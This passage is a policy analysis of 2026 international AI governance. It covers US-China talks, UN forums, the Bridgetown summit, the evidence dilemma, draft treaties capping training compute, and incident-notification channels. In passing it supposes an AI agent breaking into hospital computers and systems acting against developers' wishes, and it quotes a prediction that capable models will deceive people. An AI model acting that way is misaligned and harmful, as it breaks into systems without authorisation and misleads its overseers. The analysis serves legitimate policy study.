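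But the United States did not need persuading, because the Biden administration had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In May 2024, an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same, and American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on AI in Geneva. The dialogue could therefore have made a difference mainly by changing China's position, and China could have heard the same request directly from the American government.

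China's leaders also gave up little by agreeing to the statement. They keep tight control over their nuclear weapons and have no obvious reason to let a computer decide when to launch them. They could have agreed because they had never intended to let one decide.

Proving that the dialogue mattered would take the same kind of evidence that historians have sought for Pugwash. Researchers would need to show that the Chinese government had been undecided or opposed, that someone from the Tsinghua team briefed the officials who prepared the Lima meeting, and that those officials then changed their advice. Internal documents would be the best evidence, but interviews with several officials who had no stake in the dialogue's reputation would also help. Another test would be whether China later adopted something that the experts had agreed on but American officials had never requested, because direct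 American pressure could not explain that.

No public evidence comes close to this. The participants' account predates the Lima statement, so it cannot show how the statement came about. It seems plausible that five years of meetings made Chinese officials more familiar with the subject and less suspicious of the American request. There is much less reason to think the statement depended on those meetings.

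### Geneva, with five days to read

Official talks among all governments began with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN intended the panel's preliminary report to give delegates a common scientific starting point. The report came out on 1 July, five days before the talks, when most ministries would already have settled their positions.

Governments had designed the Geneva meeting to end with a summary by its chairs rather than a negotiated text. Guterres said it included 111 countries that had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He presumably meant international discussions, and even if the figure is only roughly right, it shows how few governments had helped to shape the earlier ones. The next dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and the panel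 is due to write its first full annual report for it.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China negotiated separately without waiting for the panel. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they agreed to hold new talks on AI safety when Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow that such talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Washington therefore has a reason to use the talks to learn about a rival as well as about a danger. The race model described earlier suggests that learning about a rival can make developers less careful.

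Trade negotiators did much of the early work on a US-China AI dialogue. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from Chinese state media, describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" on AI during economic consultations in September. The same day, Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reported that the two governments wanted a regular dialogue. Trump and Xi announced the dialogue and the incident channel later that week at the White House. The American government called it a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

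In a speech in New York on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China would use their dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". These are plans to build a shared understanding, and Bessent assigned the work to governments that were already negotiating. But he did not mention limits on what either country could build, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

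Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Two days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. After returning home, Bessent said on television that the presidents had reached an understanding about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that they agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that they agreed no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

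The two versions differ greatly. If a commander orders an attack with 500 drones that each choose their own target, the narrower version permits it because a human launched the operation. The broader version seems to require a person to take part in all 500 decisions. If the presidents meant the narrower version, they agreed to almost nothing beyond what armies already do.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the US government's broadcaster, notes that neither government included the Shenzhen understanding in a written statement after the talks, so nobody can look up what they meant. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The 2024 affirmation on nuclear weapons was also non-binding, but both governments published it. The Shenzhen understanding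 covers far more weapons, and so far it rests mostly on one official's interview.

### From the Nordic appeal to Bridgetown

Other governments have asked for more. On 21 September, the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement signed by 22 political leaders, including those of Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore. The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before releasing a model. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and summon governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

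The signatories did not say what those thresholds should be. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. France had its own initiative, President Macron's Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by late November. Macron wants companies to accept its principles before they can enter a market.

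The UN and Barbados tried to build on this momentum with the summit in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers expected about 150 people, including ministers, company executives, heads of AI safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that the organisers excluded military uses from the agenda and did not plan to negotiate an outcome.

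At the close, Guterres called on governments to begin discussing a multilateral "AI Risk Management Framework". It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that cannot yet carry out such measures. His envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. It would therefore be less binding than a framework convention, which is a treaty.

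The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That emphasis makes sense for many of the countries involved. Gill said high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A government without such a team might never learn that an AI agent had broken into its hospitals' computer systems, and so be unable to report it to anyone else. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework he wants within a year.

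### The order in which it happened

Assessment and official talks ran side by side through 2026.

| 2026 | Scientific assessment | Official talks |
|---|---|---|
| February | Second International AI Safety Report; UN members appoint the panel | New Delhi summit |
| March | The panel meets for the first time | |
| May | | The United States and China agree to new AI safety talks |
| July | The panel publishes its preliminary report | First UN Global Dialogue, in Geneva |
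| September | The panel publishes its brief on the Hugging Face attack | Norway and Finland launch their call; the United States and China agree on an incident channel |
| November | The panel meets for the second time and publishes a brief on building capacity | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; Bridgetown summit |

WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the summit in Barbados took place alongside the panel's second meeting. Unofficial discussions continued after the governments started talking. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes one at Brookings in October.

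The UN panel cannot have been a precondition for the American–Chinese talks, because the two governments agreed to the talks before the panel had published anything, and one of them had voted against its membership. The governments may have learned enough from Bengio's earlier report, the companies' disclosures and their own intelligence agencies, all of which were available by May. The July attack then gave them a concrete example before they settled on the incident channel. Like the Chernobyl conventions, the channel also requires little agreement about causes.

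The reason nobody has agreed on limits is less clear. Governments may not yet understand the danger in the same way. Trump called AI "almost completely good" in Shenzhen, while the panel's scientists say they cannot guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm. Alternatively, the United States might reject limits whatever it believed about the danger, because it is ahead and wants to stay there. Trump has given both reasons, and a year of diplomacy is too short to distinguish between these explanations. It is also too early to call the assessments a failure, since the UN panel is nine months old and governments adopted the climate convention four years after founding the IPCC.

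The incident channel may provide better evidence, because each government will have to decide which events to report and will learn from the other's choices what the other considers dangerous. When The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) appeared on 3 December, Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time within days. The two countries' armed forces had discussed how to avoid accidents at sea and in the air for decades but were still struggling to finish a memorandum on the subject.

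## Should governments negotiate about AI before they agree on the danger?

Hardly anyone who advises governments on AI wants Washington and Beijing to stop talking, but advisers disagree about what the talks should achieve. Some want the two governments to compare how they see the dangers before they negotiate. Others want small agreements now on the few dangers both already fear. A smaller group has drafted binding treaties. Critics of all such treaties want the governments to keep talking without ever signing limits.

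### Agree on the terms first

Governments may gain very little from an agreement if they understand its words differently. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, gives an example from 2015, when the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking if the intent was to help their own companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the promise did not last. Kimmel sees the same problem with AI. When Xi Jinping calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean that it should be safe for users or that China should not depend on foreign technology.

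The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in 2024, went badly for a similar reason. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted the United States to lift its controls on chip exports.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) conclude that the two governments should use their new dialogue to share information, not to negotiate. Each government would explain how it tests models for a short list of dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and what it does about those dangers. Neither would change its behaviour in return for a concession. The two sides might agree on red lines later, once they trust each other more.

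MacCarthy and Schonander's model is the 2024 statement by the United States and China on human control of nuclear weapons. They think each government already had its own reasons for the policy, so the two negotiated only when and where to announce it. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) suggests that the statement was harder to agree on, because Chinese officials distrust American proposals to reduce risk and Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere. If even this statement took real bargaining, governments may not be able to keep discussion and negotiation as separate as MacCarthy and Schonander hope.

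A shared view of AI that governments reach this year could also be out of date before they finish a treaty. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, accepts that international organisations usually begin with shared awareness of a problem, and thinks governments lack it on AI. But he expects their priorities to change each time they notice something new that AI can do. The European Union's AI Act began as a technical law about products and nearly failed when AI became a political issue, because senior politicians reopened compromises that their advisers had made. Leicht warns that governments that wait until everyone understands the situation clearly may start far too late.

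### If the proof arrives too late

Governments that act on weak evidence about AI may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first. The first International AI Safety Report, published in 2025, called this the "evidence dilemma". The UN's scientific panel gave a similar warning in July 2026.

The dilemma depends partly on timing. In the earlier example, a rule cost each of two states 4 and had an even chance of bringing each 12. Signing at once gained each state 2 on average, and waiting for the facts gained 4, provided the facts arrived before the harm. If a real danger has a one in four chance of striking first, waiting gains only 3. If the chance is three in four, waiting gains 1, and the states do better to sign at once.

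The cost of the rule matters just as much. If it costs 1 instead of 4, each state gains 5 by signing at once and at most 5.5 by waiting for proof. The states should then sign at once if the chance that the harm comes before the proof is more than one in eleven.

Nobody knows that chance for AI. Still, the example suggests that governments have good reason to adopt a light rule on limited evidence and to ask for much more evidence before they accept a burdensome one. The example also assumes that the rule works, which the long cholera quarantines of 1851 did not. Early action is therefore safest when a rule would help under several explanations of the danger, or when governments can easily revise it.

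### Small agreements about the worst dangers

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), who works on China at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the American and Chinese governments already share enough understanding to begin talks. Singer notes that a Shanghai laboratory has tested models for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to Anthropic's. Singer concludes that recognition of the most extreme risks is "no longer one-sided".

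He wants the governments to start with how to test models, including how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave. He does not want them to share specialised biological knowledge or the prompts that make models reveal sensitive data. He rejects any deal in which the United States sells China better chips in return for promises about safety. His proposal is closer to the Brookings one than it first appears, since neither would have the governments sign limits now.

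Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, would go further. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as wanting agreements that put "some constraints" on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports, which he thinks are compatible with cooperation on safety. By autumn he sounded less hopeful. According to VOA, he thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows, partly because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up.

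Some scientists in the two countries seem to fear the same things, but it is less clear that their governments do. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects warnings from Chinese experts, including Andrew Yao's prediction that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI, so it had a reason to look for such statements.

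China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described the danger differently in September. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that his main concern was that "hostile forces" would use fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumours and divide society. He also warned that countries ahead in AI might monopolise technical standards. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who thinks Beijing sees AI safety as a matter of rivalry rather than a shared humanitarian mission. Although Beijing has issued warnings about AI, it rejects US calls to slow development, according to the headline of a report by Rao (2026).

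But Chen also wrote about AI systems that find and exploit software flaws, which worry American officials too. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* reports that the hacking ability of the best models is changing how Beijing sees the danger. Singer is therefore probably right that there is enough common ground for an agreement on cyberattacks, but not for one on slowing down.

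Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, thinks governments can start with even less agreement. In the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he writes that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. He supports a proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, under which governments would align around shared definitions, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together. They would therefore develop much of their understanding of the danger under the agreement, as European governments did with acid rain.

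### Treaties already on paper

Several groups have drafted binding treaties without waiting for governments to agree on the danger. Most drafts start from the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model, counted in basic arithmetic operations. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and training needs large numbers of specialised chips, which officials can track more easily than ideas. Scholefield and colleagues compare drafts by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, by Robert Trager and colleagues, and by the campaign group PauseAI, then add their own.

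| Draft | Where the rules begin (training operations) | What would happen above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Strict regulation; above 10²⁴, only an international consortium could train models |
| Bilge | 10²³ | A joint international laboratory would do the training; above 2.5 × 10²⁵, nobody could |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Developers would need a licence, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI with others |
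| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Test results would decide whether development could continue |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A level set by government AI safety institutes | The institutes would examine models, and governments would pause any whose risk was unacceptable |

The lowest threshold is one ten-thousandth of the highest. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Nearly all these rules would therefore cover models that companies have sold for years.

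Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty. Governments would not first have to agree that any model is dangerous. They would agree on who examines the largest models, and promise to stop work on one if the examiners found an unacceptable risk. This is a clever answer to the evidence dilemma, because governments could sign before they had proof of danger, and their most demanding obligation would apply only if the examiners found such a risk.

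But someone still has to decide what is unacceptable. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe, and small changes to a test's wording can greatly alter the results. Each country's institute might also have full access only to models built at home. China would then have to accept an American finding that an American model was safe, and the United States would have to accept Chinese findings about Chinese models. Governments would therefore need a shared understanding of the tests, even if they did not agree on the danger.

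The United States and China would also both have to want such a treaty. Kimmel discusses Plan A, a scenario in which countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He suspects that China would see it as a covert attempt to contain its rise. He notes that China seems to be building up its nuclear weapons to match its rivals instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and might treat AI the same way. American officials have shown no more interest than China has.

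Scholefield and colleagues accept that a treaty may require people to see the risk differently, and that people may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to be required to report incidents in the meantime. That brings them closer to people who want only narrow agreements. The reported incidents could also supply some of the evidence that MacCarthy and Schonander want governments to discuss.

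### Talk, but sign nothing

*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the Washington think tank R Street Institute, supports talks but opposes binding limits, because a country that keeps to them could lose to one that doesn't. It gives two examples. In 1922 five naval powers limited the total tonnage of their battleships. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, leaving the others with fleets planned around limits that a likely enemy no longer accepted. In 1972 governments agreed to ban biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly built one of the largest programmes in history.

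R Street expects AI to be even harder to limit by treaty, because it has no measure equivalent to naval tonnage. Inspectors can measure a battleship, but a research programme that obeys a treaty may look just like one that breaks it.

Both examples are weaker than they appear. R Street accepts that the naval treaty seemed to work for about ten years, and Leicht cites it as a success that became possible once Britain could no longer afford the naval arms race and the United States had little need of more ships. The ban on biological weapons had no inspectors, so it is a warning only against treaties that nobody can check. R Street also praises the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow as the kind of talk it favours, but the two governments set it up by signing a memorandum in June 1963.

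R Street's objection therefore applies mainly to limits that a government can gain an advantage by breaking. A government that hides a forbidden training run may get ahead of its rivals, so the objection is strong against a cap on training that can't be checked. It is weak against a duty to share warnings, because failing to report an accident may spare a government embarrassment but doesn't make its AI systems more powerful.

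Verification could eventually narrow the first category. Officials can look for large data centres by satellite, track chip shipments and measure electricity use, as Scholefield and colleagues describe. These methods reveal roughly how much computing power a country has, but much less about what its developers do with it. Devices built into chips might reveal more, but they need further research.

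### One rule for two fears

Governments may be able to accept the same rule for different reasons. Suppose government A fears misuse, in which criminals or enemies use AI to attack it, while government B fears loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes. An AI agent belonging to a company in country B then breaks into a hospital's computers in country A.

Suppose an AI agent causes an incident involving two countries. Officials in country A, which mainly fears attacks, want to know who sent the agent, while officials in country B, which mainly fears runaway systems, want to know whether anyone did. Nobody can tell them in the first few hours, but both need to know which system it is, what it has reached, whether it is still running and who can switch it off. A rule requiring governments to share this information within 24 hours would help A stop an attack and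 help B contain a runaway system. Both could sign it without agreeing on which danger is greater, and they could still interpret the incident differently afterwards.

This would be an incompletely theorized agreement, like the one behind the ABM Treaty. Stix and Maas (2021) recommended such agreements for AI in *Bridging the Gap*, but between researchers who worry about present harms and those who worry about future systems, not between states. They think the method suits disputes that are unlikely to end soon and concern something urgent. The dispute over loss of control seems to meet both conditions.

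InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September on a communication channel for AI incidents, without saying which incidents would justify using it or what information each would share. They still need to define what would trigger its use, and specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely one was an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

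The July attack on Hugging Face would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Governments can settle this difference by setting a threshold, much as they did when they decided which nuclear accidents to report. Triolo points out that they would also need domestic laws requiring companies to report to them before they could pass on any warnings.

### Where the different reasons come back

The two governments' reasons for the rule matter again in borderline cases. If somebody used AI to make a convincing fake video of Xi making an announcement, Chen's ministry would probably call it a serious AI incident. An American official might call it a forgery, or even legally protected satire. The governments could leave such videos out of the rule, as negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban, but then the rule would not address one of China's main fears.

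A limit on AI development is harder to negotiate because governments must agree on what to measure. A government that fears misuse cares most about who can get a model, so it would worry much more about a fairly small one that anyone can download and alter than about a huge one that a company keeps locked away. A government that fears loss of control may worry most about the huge one, even if nobody outside the company ever uses it. A cap on the number of operations used to train a model would satisfy the second government but leave out much of what worries the first.

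The measure also goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in two years, and a cap fixed at today's level would no longer stop it. Miotti and Wasil therefore want governments to review the threshold at least once a year. But each review would reopen the question of how capable a model must be before it is dangerous, which the two governments avoided when they signed.

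Stix and Maas warn that an agreement can be brittle if the parties never discussed their reasons for it, because they can't tell when it will break down. They also worry that a quick deal may end a conversation that would have led to a better deal. And if the parties agree only on a vague principle, such as responsible development, they get neither an honest debate nor a usable rule. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control. Few would object to that principle, but no company could tell from it what to change.

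### What thirteen specialists expected

Kimmel polled two groups of specialists for the newsletter ChinaTalk before the September summit. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues about it. They gave each of twelve possible topics for official talks one score from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance of real progress, and another for value in reducing serious risks. Kimmel took the topics from news coverage and an earlier study of subjects for American–Chinese dialogue.

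Both groups thought cooperation on the topics would be valuable, but they disagreed about what was possible. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, on which the governments had already made their 2024 statement, and the use of new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The AI safety group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

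When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics did best:

- the risk that current or coming models could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks
- controls on models to prevent biological misuse
- dangers from groups that are not states
- nuclear risk

Kimmel explains the success of the first three by noting that specialists can discuss them technically and that the two governments' interests mostly align.

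He polled only thirteen people, found through his own contacts and their referrals, so they cannot represent the two professions, and none were Chinese officials. The difference between the groups is still informative. The former officials had watched talks collapse over Taiwan or a spy balloon, so they may have been judging relations with China more than AI as a topic for talks. More research on AI would not necessarily make them more hopeful.

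### From a hotline to a cap on training

Possible rules can be placed in rough order by how much governments must understand in common before the rules can work.

| Rule | What governments must agree on | What they can go on disputing |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Who answers | Almost everything else |
| Incident notification | Which events count and what to report | Why the system behaved as it did |
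| Exchange of testing methods | Which dangers are worth testing for | How likely those dangers are |
| Matching declarations, as on nuclear weapons | Wording that means the same to both | Each side's reasons |
| Acceptance of each other's test results | What a test measures and who may run it | What to do about a bad result |
| Pause after a failed test | What risk is unacceptable and who decides | Whether any present model carries that risk |
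| Cap on training | A unit, a level, a way to check it, and that the limit is worth its cost | Which disaster the cap would prevent |

Measures that require little shared understanding can still be politically difficult. A hotline requires almost none, yet it can fail. During the spy balloon crisis of 2023, the American defense secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on an emergency line, and the Chinese military did not take the call. The governments needed a promise to answer rather than a better understanding of balloons, and perhaps they also needed regular test calls to make answering routine.

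Governments can agree on a cap without fully agreeing about causes. European governments could agree to a crude cut in sulphur emissions in 1985 because a tonne of sulphur meant the same thing in Oslo and Moscow, and governments had a shared way to measure it.

The number of operations used to train a model also gives governments a shared unit, but they can't yet measure it reliably in each other's data centres, and the same number produces a more capable model each year. A cap would also restrict a technology that both powers expect to make them richer and stronger. They could probably sign one while still disagreeing about which disaster it would prevent, but they are much less likely to sign if one of them thinks the other could exceed the limit undetected.
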